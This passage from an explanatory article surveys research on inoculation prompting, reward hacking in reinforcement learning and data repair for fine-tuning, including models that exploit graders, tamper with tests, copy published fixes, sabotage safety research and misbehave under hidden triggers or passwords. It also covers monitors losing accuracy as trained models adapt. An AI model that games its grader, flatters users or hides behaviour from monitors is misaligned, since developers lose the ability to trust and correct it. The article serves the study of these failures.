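The stratified method changes both the prompts and the number of times each clean example appears. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the clean examples just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on all of them. Repetition alone improved on ordinary uniform inoculation, and giving the clean examples their own prompts improved the results further. Both versions required the developer to know which examples were clean, but only the stratified one used the prompts to show the model which they were.

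The 250 clean examples are valuable even without the rest of the file. Models trained on them alone, with each example repeated about 20 times to match the length of the other training runs, averaged 0.91 for the desired trait on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.97 for stratified inoculation. They also leaked less, at 0.046 compared with 0.115. But in the financial setting, 287 of 600 replies had to be excluded because the text was too corrupted to score reliably, compared with 2 of 600 when the model saw each example once. The suspect data therefore helped preserve the desired trait, but much of the suppression of the fault came from the small clean set.

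Repeating clean examples can make up for having few of them, but only to a point. Using 250 clean examples five times each produced slightly less leakage than using 1,250 different ones once. Even 50 clean examples, 1% of the file, greatly reduced leakage when repeated. Repeating the 250 until they filled half the training positions increased leakage slightly, mostly because of the financial setting.

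### The unequal cost of labelling errors

No company will sort its log perfectly. To measure the effect of sorting mistakes, the researchers swapped some answers for their clean or faulty counterparts while leaving the prompts unchanged. The table shows the average score for the undesired trait under the six kinds of prompt that did not ask for it.

| Share of the group mislabelled | Faulty examples marked clean | Clean examples marked suspect |
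|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

Pairing a faulty reply with an ordinary prompt teaches the model the fault as a general habit, and the method repeats that reply five times. At the 5% error rate, about a dozen faulty replies in the clean group raised leakage by a third. When a clean reply is paired with the inoculation prompt, it only weakens the link between that prompt and the fault. These errors did little harm, even though they affected three times as many training positions at the same percentage.

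The internet company should therefore be strict about which replies it calls clean. Suppose one screening rule labels 1,000 replies as clean, but 100 of them flatter the customer. A stricter rule labels 250 as clean, and two of them flatter the customer. The stricter rule is better, although it leaves hundreds of good replies among the suspects. The company doesn't need to classify those, because any uncertain reply gets the inoculation prompt.

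The errors in the experiment were random, but a real screening rule may keep missing the same kind of fault. If the company searched for compliments, for example, it would catch "What a great diagnosis!" but miss a reply that accepts the wrong explanation without praising it. The clean group would then teach the assistant to do the same. *Don't Inoculate Everything* acknowledges this limitation and does not test the selection of clean examples from an unlabelled file.

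The method depends on accurate information about which examples are clean. When half of the supposedly clean examples were faulty, leakage was 58.9, compared with 52.9 for uniform inoculation, even though truly clean answers filled more of the training positions (12.5% versus 5%). The prompts were the same as in the successful version, but they now told the model to treat many faulty answers as ordinary behaviour.

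Such information might even help with the old prices, which an instruction alone can't correct. If the company checks 250 replies against its price list and trains on them under ordinary prompts, the model could learn the right prices from the replies that mention them. The six settings did not include factual errors of this kind, so the company would have to test whether a few checked prices can outweigh thousands of unchecked replies.

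### Weakening the remaining trigger

By design, a model trained with stratified inoculation still learns to produce the fault when given the inoculation prompt. In the setting with French and capital letters, about 91% of the letters were capitals with the exact prompt. Other requests for capitals produced only 14% on average.

Dilution weakens this trigger by putting the inoculation prompt on some clean answers as well. When the researchers replaced half of the faulty answers under the prompt with clean ones, the fault under that prompt fell by roughly half on average. The earlier two-answer calculation predicts this drop, since the model learns the mixture it is trained on. The desired trait remained strong, and average leakage under other prompts did not increase.

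The experiment required up to 1,875 additional clean answers, which a company with a noisy log may not have. But the company's strict screening would leave many good replies among the suspects, and those would dilute the prompt without any extra work. The tests also used a temperature of 1. If the assistant always picks the most likely reply, dilution might not help until clean replies outnumber flattering ones under that prompt.

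In an experiment described in the earlier version of *Don't Inoculate Everything*, some clean examples had rephrasings of the inoculation prompt. New requests for the fault then had much less effect, but the original prompt had about as much effect as before.

Password-locking takes another approach. Instead of weakening the trigger, it tries to make the trigger depend on a word that customers don't know. The researchers chose "dziew", a rare string that each model reads as a single token, and trained the models as follows:

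- Faulty examples had the inoculation prompt followed by "only when dziew is present".
- Of the clean examples, 30% had the inoculation prompt and 70% had the usual varied prompts.
- In both clean groups, three quarters of the examples included a wrong password and the rest had none.

In the sycophancy setting, the inoculation prompt gave an average score of 75.1 with the correct password and 22.5 without any password. Other prompts also partly unlocked the behaviour. Putting the password in square brackets gave 39.6, with large differences between runs, and using the correct password with an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt gave 45.7. Training with passwords can also make the fault worse when the correct password is given. In the sports setting, 49.6% of coherent answers to unrelated questions were harmful with the correct password, compared with 25.9% for a model trained on the same examples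 without passwords and tested with the inoculation prompt.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can remove the password from incoming messages. *Mark, Don't Erase* makes this control stricter by putting its special token at the start of the model's reply, where the server can write it but a user can't. A user who pastes the token into a question gets a refusal. These protections work only while the company controls what reaches the model. If the company published the weights, anyone who knew the password or token could put it in the right place.

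## When the model writes its own training answers

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the answers itself. It answers each question several times, and a grader (a program, a person or another model) gives each answer a score called the reward. Training makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. The updated model then answers again, and the cycle repeats. A training prompt therefore affects which answers the model produces as well as what it learns from them, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the answers are fixed and the prompt affects only the learning.

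### A flawed grader

The internet company could train its assistant this way by having customers rate several draft replies to each question. The assistant would no longer copy the mistakes in the company's log. But flattered customers leave better ratings, so training would still reward flattery. Using a grader that prefers faulty answers has much the same effect as training on a file of faulty answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a similar case, a medical conversation task that partly rewards the model for sycophancy.

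Automatic graders have weaknesses too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own language models, describes models that were given bug reports and asked to fix the software. Some found the published fix and copied it. Their code passed the tests, so training would have reinforced the copying without making the models better at fixing bugs. This is reward hacking, like the hard-coded Python answers, except that here the models found the trick themselves.

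A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the average reward r̄ for the same question. In simplified form, it changes the weights to increase

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) log p(yᵢ | s, x)

where s is the training prompt. Supervised fine-tuning gives every answer in the file the same positive weight. Here the weight depends on the grader, and it is negative for answers that score below average.

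If p is the probability of a faulty answer under the training prompt, and the grader gives faulty answers d more points on average than good ones, the log-odds of the fault move upwards in proportion to

d · p(1 − p)

In supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding push was q − p, which reaches zero when the model shows the fault as often as the file does. In reinforcement learning, the push continues until nearly every answer is faulty. If flattering replies average 4.2 stars and careful ones 4.0, the small difference makes training slow, but with enough training the assistant would still flatter almost always. Developers often stop earlier or penalize the model for moving too far from the original.

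### How the prompt changes what the model practises

The push also depends on how often the fault appears, which the prompt can change. The table shows a hypothetical case where d is 1.

| Training prompt | Faulty answers at the start | Push at the start | Rise in log-odds needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the fault | 0.1% | 0.001 | 11.5 |
| Neutral | 1% | 0.010 | 9.2 |
| Asks for the fault | 50% | 0.250 | 4.6 |

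Asking the model for the fault makes it write many more faulty answers to learn from, so the fault takes over its answers sooner. But the model has to change less overall to reach that point, so inoculation may still work.

A prompt that forbids the fault slows the process, and may prevent it if the model never produces a faulty answer. But if the model does produce one and it scores well, training makes that answer more likely even with the instruction present, which teaches the model to disregard the instruction.

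In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights on programming problems. The system prompt described weaknesses in the grading and told the models not to exploit them, but all four learned to exploit them under most of the training settings.

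The researchers then trained the smallest model with six versions of the prompt. One had no added sentence and another had a neutral one. Two discouraged hacking, one by forbidding it and the other by calling it misaligned. The last two encouraged it, one by permitting it and the other by asking for it. The model learned to hack with all six. As the calculation predicts, the wording affected how quickly it learned, and it learned fastest when the prompt encouraged hacking.

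### Generating under one prompt and training under another

A developer can use one prompt when the model writes its answers and a different one when the model is trained on them. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues introduced a method of this kind called recontextualization. As *Conditional misalignment* describes it, the model writes answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and is then trained on those answers as if it had written them under prompts that permit misbehaviour.

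The internet company could ask for drafts with the instruction "Check the customer's explanation before you agree with it." After customers rated the drafts, it would replace that instruction with "Behave as if the customer's diagnosis is correct" and train on the result. In the formula, the model writes the answers yᵢ under the discouraging prompt, and s is the permissive prompt.

The discouraging prompt should produce fewer flattering drafts. Careful drafts are unlikely under the permissive prompt, so training on those that score well changes the model more than training on the remaining flattering drafts, which are already fairly likely under that prompt. The aim is a model that avoids misbehaviour even when its instructions permit it. After ordinary inoculation, the training instruction often still triggers the misbehaviour.

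Recontextualization doesn't change the grader, so the developer doesn't have to find and fix every weakness in the scoring. Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation only in supervised fine-tuning, but they cite Azarbal and colleagues as evidence that changing the prompts can also reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

The method has possible drawbacks. Training the assistant to answer carefully when told to agree with the customer also trains it to ignore an instruction, and it could learn to ignore legitimate instructions too. On-policy answers are those the model itself writes in the situation it is trained on. Swapping the prompts makes the data less on-policy, because a careful reply written under one instruction may be unlikely under the other. If the discouraging prompt has no effect on the model, the drafts will contain as much flattery as before, and the swap becomes a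 form of ordinary inoculation.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's production training

The most influential test of inoculation in reinforcement learning is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable graders, taken from the company's own training programme. Models that learned to exploit the graders also became misaligned in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists sabotage of safety research and reasoning about harmful goals among the effects.

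MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the training prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable. The models still hacked during training, but *Conditional misalignment* reports that their broader misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. The models both wrote their answers and trained on them under this prompt, but were tested for misalignment without it.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the technique in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview.

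Outside researchers have had mixed results reproducing the benefit. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by exploiting the grader. They described the exploits in the prompt and trained the model five times for each condition. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned. Models trained with prompts that called hacking acceptable also hacked, but they were about as misaligned as models that had never learned to hack. Since honest solutions could not pass these tests, the experiment doesn't show whether the prompt would interfere with learning to program.

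Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation. They tried six prompt wordings, and on two of the tests misalignment was highest with the prompts that encouraged hacking. But they did only one training run per wording, and they accept that the mostly low misalignment rates and wide error bars make the results hard to interpret. They also trained these models with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and later runs suggested that this penalty can reduce misalignment. With so little misalignment to prevent, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

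Studies also disagree about whether reward hacking causes broad misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that reward hacking did not lead to egregious misalignment when training used only RL. A developer would need to check that training on a flawed grader causes broad misalignment in its own model before crediting a prompt with preventing it.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could give the permission in advance instead of repeating it in every training prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, for example because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Its combined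 scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

The same message therefore helped when it was in the prompt but not when the model was trained on it beforehand. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents were too weak to undo an association between hacking and misalignment that the model had learned in pretraining, and may even have strengthened it. They tested only one model and one set of tasks. Even so, a developer could not have predicted the result by asking the model what it thought of reward hacking.

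### Whether the model still exploits the grader

These studies mainly measure broad misalignment. A model can avoid that and still exploit a grader whenever it gets the chance. This exploitation matters more to a company that wants working code. *Steering RL Training* measured it in Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on programming problems. A weakness in the grading let the model interfere with the tests of its solution. Before training, the model did so or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After training, in about 79% of answers, it passed by interfering with the tests instead of solving the problem, although no prompt had described the weakness or suggested using it.

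The researchers tried several inoculation prompts, with three training runs for each. Some gave passing the tests as the only aim, some encouraged the model to look for weaknesses, and some described the weakness directly. When the researchers removed the prompts after training, some models rarely hacked, while others had learned the fault almost completely. The most protective prompt combined the aim of passing the tests with a description of the weakness, but it also damaged programming skill the most.

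*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a much clearer effect using an inoculation prompt adapted from Wichers and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the grader in nearly 100% of answers with the prompt and almost none without it. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and had not become a general habit. This looks like conditionalisation, so a similar instruction from a user might bring the hacking back. Part of the difference may also arise because the prompt points the models to the grader's weakness.

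The two studies used different tasks, models and prompts, so it isn't clear why one got a much better result. The spread of results in *Steering RL Training* shows that a single successful run is poor evidence. Chance matters more in reinforcement learning than in training on a fixed file, because an exploit the model happens to find early changes the answers it writes from then on.

*Steering RL Training* also compared inoculation with correcting the grader's mistakes. A monitor flagged answers that exploited the weakness, and training either penalised those answers or left them out. With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate stayed at about 0% when the answers were penalised and 0.9% when they were left out. Both methods produced models that programmed better than models trained on the same problems without the weakness, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

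Real monitors make mistakes. When the researchers reduced the monitor's accuracy to 90%, the model still learned to hack in one of the three runs with penalties, and the average hacking rate was 15%. When another language model acted as the monitor, it identified reward hacking with 67% accuracy on a prepared set of answers but only about 50% during training.

In the runs where hacking took hold, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy between the start and end of training. The model's answers may have become harder to judge. In one run they became unusually long, and the monitor was less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs with hacking to establish the cause, but answers in reinforcement learning can adapt to the filter that screens them, unlike examples in a fixed file.

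### Fine-tuning a model on its own filtered answers

The inoculated models in *Conditional misalignment* became misaligned again under many ordinary prompts, but Anthropic reported a large and useful reduction in misalignment. One difference is that Anthropic's models wrote their own training answers. To test whether this matters, the researchers used a simpler procedure that shares some features with reinforcement learning. A model writes answers under the inoculation prompt, a filter discards some, and supervised fine-tuning uses the rest with the same prompt.

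Without the filter, the model would have almost nothing to learn, because if its answers contain the fault with probability p, then q equals p and the push q − p is zero. The filter therefore acts as a crude grader that gives each answer full marks or none.

The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B trivia questions with a system prompt that told them to give obviously incorrect answers and to be truthful about everything else. One answer placed Mars eleventh from the Sun. To ensure that the data had something for a model to learn, the researchers discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a". They also removed refusals, correct answers and answers that hinted at the deception. This left 6,000 questions with a false answer from each model.

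GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers and, separately, on Qwen's, then asked general questions to detect emergent misalignment. With the exact training prompt restored, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under two similar prompts, one asking for "obvious answers" and the other for "right answers".

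The benefit varied with the model, the filter and the prompt. The table gives the share of misaligned answers under the exact training prompt.

| Model trained | Training set-up | Own answers | Another model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Original prompt and filter | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original prompt and filter | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original prompt, stricter filter | 2.3% | 11.5% |
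| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Longer prompt presenting the lies as a game | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Longer prompt presenting the lies as a game | 15.1% | 16.1% |

*Conditional misalignment* attributes the gap under the stricter filter to GPT-4.1's answers becoming more foreign to Qwen. But the rate after training on those answers hardly changed, while the rate after training on Qwen's own answers fell. The new filter was stricter for GPT-4.1 but accepted 45% of Qwen's answers instead of 22%, so the accepted Qwen answers may have been closer to what Qwen would normally write, leaving it with less to learn. If so, a model's own answers lose some of their advantage when the filter or grader is very selective.

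In a more direct test, five models wrote false answers to the same questions, and the researchers ranked the answers by how probable they were under the model to be trained. After training with inoculation on the most probable answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time under the training prompt. The rate was 8.7% at the fourth of five levels and 7.4% at the fifth. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8% at the fourth level. This fits the explaining-away account, since answers that are already likely leave the model less to learn. But the less probable answers also came more often from other models, so they may have differed in other ways.

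Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 trained on its own insecure code still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 28.7% of the time, compared with 57.7% after training on code written by Claude. When the training requests gave an educational reason for the insecure code, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment, even when the test questions mentioned preparing a class. The model trained on Claude's answers gave misaligned answers to those class-related questions 8.0% of the time.

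### Adding the model's reasoning

Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and that reasoning was included in training. The reasoning may explain the fault in an answer as an inoculation prompt does, for example by noting that the user wants a wrong answer. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by training DeepSeek-V3.1 on false answers from Qwen3-32B, with and without the reasoning before them.

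Under the exact training prompt, the misalignment rate was 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning and 6.3% when it didn't. The paper compares these figures with the 18.4% from its earlier experiment, but that exaggerates the effect of including the reasoning, because most of the drop occurred even without it. The answers themselves had also changed. Qwen had written the earlier ones without reasoning first, and the filter had limited them to eight words, whereas the new ones had at least 20. Reasoning had a similar but weaker effect when the researchers trained Qwen3-32B.

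These experiments used one round of supervised fine-tuning rather than the repeated cycle of reinforcement learning. They suggest that on-policy answers and written reasoning both contributed to Anthropic's result. Another experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues suggests the same. They inserted a prompt permitting reward hacking into finished training episodes, then used the episodes for supervised fine-tuning. This did not prevent misalignment, particularly when the model was acting as an agent. Recontextualization also changes the prompt after the model has written its answers, but the model writes them under a discouraging prompt, so this result doesn't show that recontextualization would fail.

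*Conditional misalignment* suggests that inoculation also works less well when a model already strongly associates the fault with malice. With the strongest triggers, the fault came back most often for the Hitler persona, less often for insecure code and least often for GPT-4.1's own false answers. This order is consistent with the suggestion, but the experiments measured different behaviours and used different prompts. Models probably associate flattery with malice less than any of these, so inoculation would work better for the internet company. The company would still have to test its assistant for flattery itself, because customers' ratings would continue to reward it.

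## Repairing the data compared with prompting

Every prompt discussed so far leaves the faulty answers in the training file. A developer can instead remove them, correct them, or add enough good examples to outnumber them. A developer can also retrain the finished model on clean data.

Checking data has become cheap, which weakens the usual argument for prompting, that an instruction costs almost nothing. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) puts the cost of having a language model rate 378,341 training examples at $500. At that price, rating 10,000 of the internet company's replies would cost about $13. A developer who can describe a fault well enough to write a prompt about it can often give the same description to a model that checks the examples.

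### Filtering

Suppose a log contains 10,000 replies, 1,000 of them faulty. A filter removes 90% of the faulty replies (900) and 5% of the clean ones (450). Of the 8,650 replies left, about 1.2% are faulty. The table compares this log with two worse ones that go through the same filter.

| Faulty before | Clean before | Faulty after | Clean after | Share faulty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |
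| 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 4,750 | 9.5% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 950 | 48.6% |

The filter keeps 10% of the faulty examples and 95% of the clean ones, so in each case it divides the odds that an example is faulty by 9.5. If the model reproduces the proportions in its training data, R is 0.88 for the first log and 0.46 for the last. Unlike a corrective prompt, the filter changes what the model learns, so the company can use the model without adding instructions.

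The 100 faulty replies that remain in the first log are easy to overlook. Someone who read 100 of the 8,650 replies at random would have nearly a one-in-three chance of finding no fault. The remaining faulty replies do more harm if the filter keeps missing the same kind of fault, such as the refunds promised to business customers.

Filtering cannot help if every useful example has the fault. For example, if every patient reply in the log also flatters the customer, a filter strict enough to remove the flattery will remove all the patient replies. Inoculation prompting lets developers keep those replies in the training data, which is its main advantage over filtering.

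Filtering also fails when nobody can detect the fault, and sometimes no individual example is faulty. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in their own context, then tested the models in a context where the same behaviour was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. A reviewer checking each training example would have correctly approved them all and missed the problem, and a prompt would not help until someone noticed it.

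### Correcting the answers

Relabelling replaces a suspect answer with a better one, so the developer keeps the question. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, automated this with the model that was about to be fine-tuned:

1. The model answers each training question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and reflection.
2. A checker compares both answers with the one in the file. If they agree, the example counts as clean.
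3. For each remaining question, the program finds the most similar clean examples and puts them in the prompt, and the model answers again.
4. A reviewing step combines this answer with the reasoned one to produce a new label.
5. The program keeps the half of the relabelled examples in which the model was most confident, and adds them to the clean ones.

The researchers corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the training answers and tested the method on five datasets. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions.

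| Method | MMLU, 30% noise | 50% | 70% | PubMedQA, 30% noise | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 66.4 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| Model selects the good examples itself | 59.1 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 | 46.0 | 22.6 |
| RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 75.0 |

RobustFT prevented the damage even when most of the answers were wrong. But it scored only two to four points higher on these two tests than the model without fine-tuning, so most of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came from not making the model worse. A developer with data this noisy should first check whether fine-tuning is worth doing. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on fully clean data, so we can't calculate R.

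Luo and colleagues conclude that models are poor at spotting noise on their own. Their figures are less clear-cut, since letting the model select examples did better than ordinary fine-tuning in three of the six columns. The checker does seem to matter, because without it, accuracy on MMLU at 30% noise fell to 65.3, the same as with no fine-tuning.

Like a corrective prompt, the method can only use what the model has already learned. It could probably correct a wrong diagnosis, but it would treat both the old and new prices of the basic plan as suspect and might then copy whichever one appeared in similar replies.

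A developer can also keep the suspect answers but give them less influence, by adding a weight wᵢ to each term of the loss:

L(θ) = − Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

A weight of 0 removes an answer from training, and a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) used such weights to train models to mark the names in a text, with training labels written by other language models. Treating each type of labelling error separately worked better than treating them all alike. But the best settings depended on which model had written the labels, and the researchers tested only two small models that label text instead of generating it.

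### When a model rewrites the data

The internet company could use a language model to rewrite its flattering replies, keeping the repair advice and dropping the praise. This would fix a fault that appears in every example, which filtering cannot do. However, the rewriting model might add its own habits to the replies.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They told one copy of the model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 10,000 of these.

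The fresh copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. For eagles, the difference was 11.1 points. When the dolphin-loving model instead paraphrased sentences insulting dolphins, such as one calling them vicious bullies, the difference for dolphins was still 18.1 points.

The effect was much weaker for the other three animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant. The writer and the learner were also copies of the same model, and nobody has shown that flattery would spread through paraphrases in this way. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such transfer to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish its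 details, so it is hard to tell whether LoRA explains their result. They suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model for unwanted traits. The internet company could use its existing test to check whether the rewriting model agrees with wrong diagnoses.

### Tracing which examples do the damage

Unlike filtering, which starts from a description of the fault, data attribution traces the trained model's bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it. Retraining the model once without each example would measure that example's effect directly, but this would take far too much compute, so researchers estimate the effect.

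Xiao and Aranguri applied this to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published their training data. Part of its training taught the model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. Afterwards, the model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between refusing and complying, and compared this with how it differed between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair. Where the two differences pointed the same way, the pair had probably encouraged harmful replies. Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with the harmful answer marked as preferred. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining lowered the rate of harmful replies by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead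 lowered it by 78%, to 1.7%.

Scoring all the pairs this way cost about $30, compared with $500 for a language model's ratings, and neither figure includes retraining. Xiao and Aranguri also found the fault without knowing what to look for, by grouping ordinary user requests according to which training pairs seemed to have changed the model's replies. Someone still had to look through the groups, most of which might reflect harmless changes such as bold headings.

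Attribution achieves much less when every example is bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then estimated the influence of each example. In the simpler of their two methods, this is

influence of example i = cos(gᵢ, g)

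where gᵢ is the direction in which training on the example moves the weights, and g is the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and −1 when they are opposite.

The researchers removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
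| A random 20% | almost unchanged |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

Influence scores therefore identify real differences between examples. But even if clean training would leave no misalignment, removing the worst fifth gives an R of only 0.11. Models trained only on the examples with little influence still became misaligned, and a random 5% of the file, about 300 examples, produced as much misalignment as the whole file. For data like this, inoculation did far better than removing examples on ordinary test questions, although those tests didn't include the prompts that bring back a suppressed fault.

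A filter that is better at recognising bad advice is not necessarily better at preventing its effects. In a file that was half good advice and half bad, WildGuard, a program that rates text for harmfulness, told the two apart almost perfectly. The influence scores were less accurate at this, yet Paulo and colleagues report that filtering by influence worked better. They couldn't say what made an example influential. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but the link was moderate.

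The scores also depend on the model. Removing the examples that mattered most for a Qwen or Llama model usually helped OLMo less than removing those that mattered most for OLMo itself. For two of the three datasets, some models' rankings of the examples were negatively correlated. A developer who switches to a new model would have to compute the scores again.

### Diluting the fault with clean data

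A developer who can't identify the bad examples may add good ones until the bad ones are a small minority. This often works on ordinary tests, as it did with the earlier mixtures of good and bad advice. *Conditional misalignment* examined whether adding good examples removes the fault or only makes it harder to find.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. The poisoned recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The researchers then asked the models general questions in two versions, one of which mentioned fish or the sea.

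With 20% poisoned recipes in its fine-tuning data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of the questions and matched the original model on a test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even to the ordinary versions.

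The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The researchers tested the models with and without a system prompt asking for every answer as a Python string. Without the prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The rates were much higher when the prompt was used.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, coding-style prompt | GPT-4.1, coding-style prompt |
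|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment under this prompt. Misalignment still appeared when only 5% of the data was insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, including when bad security advice replaced the code. The trigger there was a request to explain something "as if I'm a complete beginner", which users often write.

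As with the business-account refunds, the important figure is the share of bad answers among the examples that the model treats as alike. Adding conversations lowers the share of bad answers in the whole file, but every coding example is still insecure. Similarly, the recipe data had no safe fish recipes to contradict the poisoned ones. If this explanation is right, the clean data should cover the same subject as the fault. The internet company would need correct refund decisions for business customers, and good replies about routers would not replace them, however many it added.

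The choice of clean examples may matter in other ways too. *Conditional misalignment* cites a comparison of defences in which the most effective one added general instruction examples that a well-behaved model would be likely to write and a misaligned model would not. The comparison didn't show whether a trigger could still bring the fault back.

### Training on clean data afterwards

Developers can also train a model on the clean data after the faulty data instead of mixing the two. Wang and colleagues did this with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code reduced misalignment on their questions from about 15% to 0.1%, and the remaining 0.1% came from one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

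Later work found similar results on other models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of clean data. Misalignment was low after training on most of the clean sets, regardless of how they related to the original fault.

In its third experiment, *Conditional misalignment* repeated the repair by training on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations after training on the insecure code, and also tested with the coding-style prompt. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment was close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding-style prompt.

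Both findings can hold because ordinary questions reveal only the general tendency to misbehave, which a few correct examples can reverse. The coding-style prompt also reveals misbehavior the model has tied to code, and training on conversations that never resemble code is unlikely to change that. Wang and colleagues' secure code might have repaired both the general tendency and the misbehavior tied to code, since the original fault was also in code, but they didn't test their model with a coding-style prompt. They found that the model repaired with secure code wrote insecure code less often than the one repaired with health advice.

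The remaining fault is also small. A rate of 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, given eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs. *Conditional misalignment* treats this as a warning about false confidence, but it is also a very large improvement on the untreated model. The paper cites a result that is a stronger warning, from MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking models at Anthropic. Safety training on conversations removed the misalignment from conversations, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

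It is also unclear how long such a repair lasts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained models on alternating rounds of bad and good data and found that the outcome depended on superficial features of the text. Once the researchers had evened out these features, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. A company that fine-tunes its assistant on each month's new replies should therefore test it again after each update.

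Stopping fine-tuning earlier may make some repairs unnecessary. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that emergent misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning its task. Only two of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned consistently across training runs. In a further test with medical data, stopping early prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases. Developers should check that a model has the problem before applying any remedy.

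### Choosing a remedy

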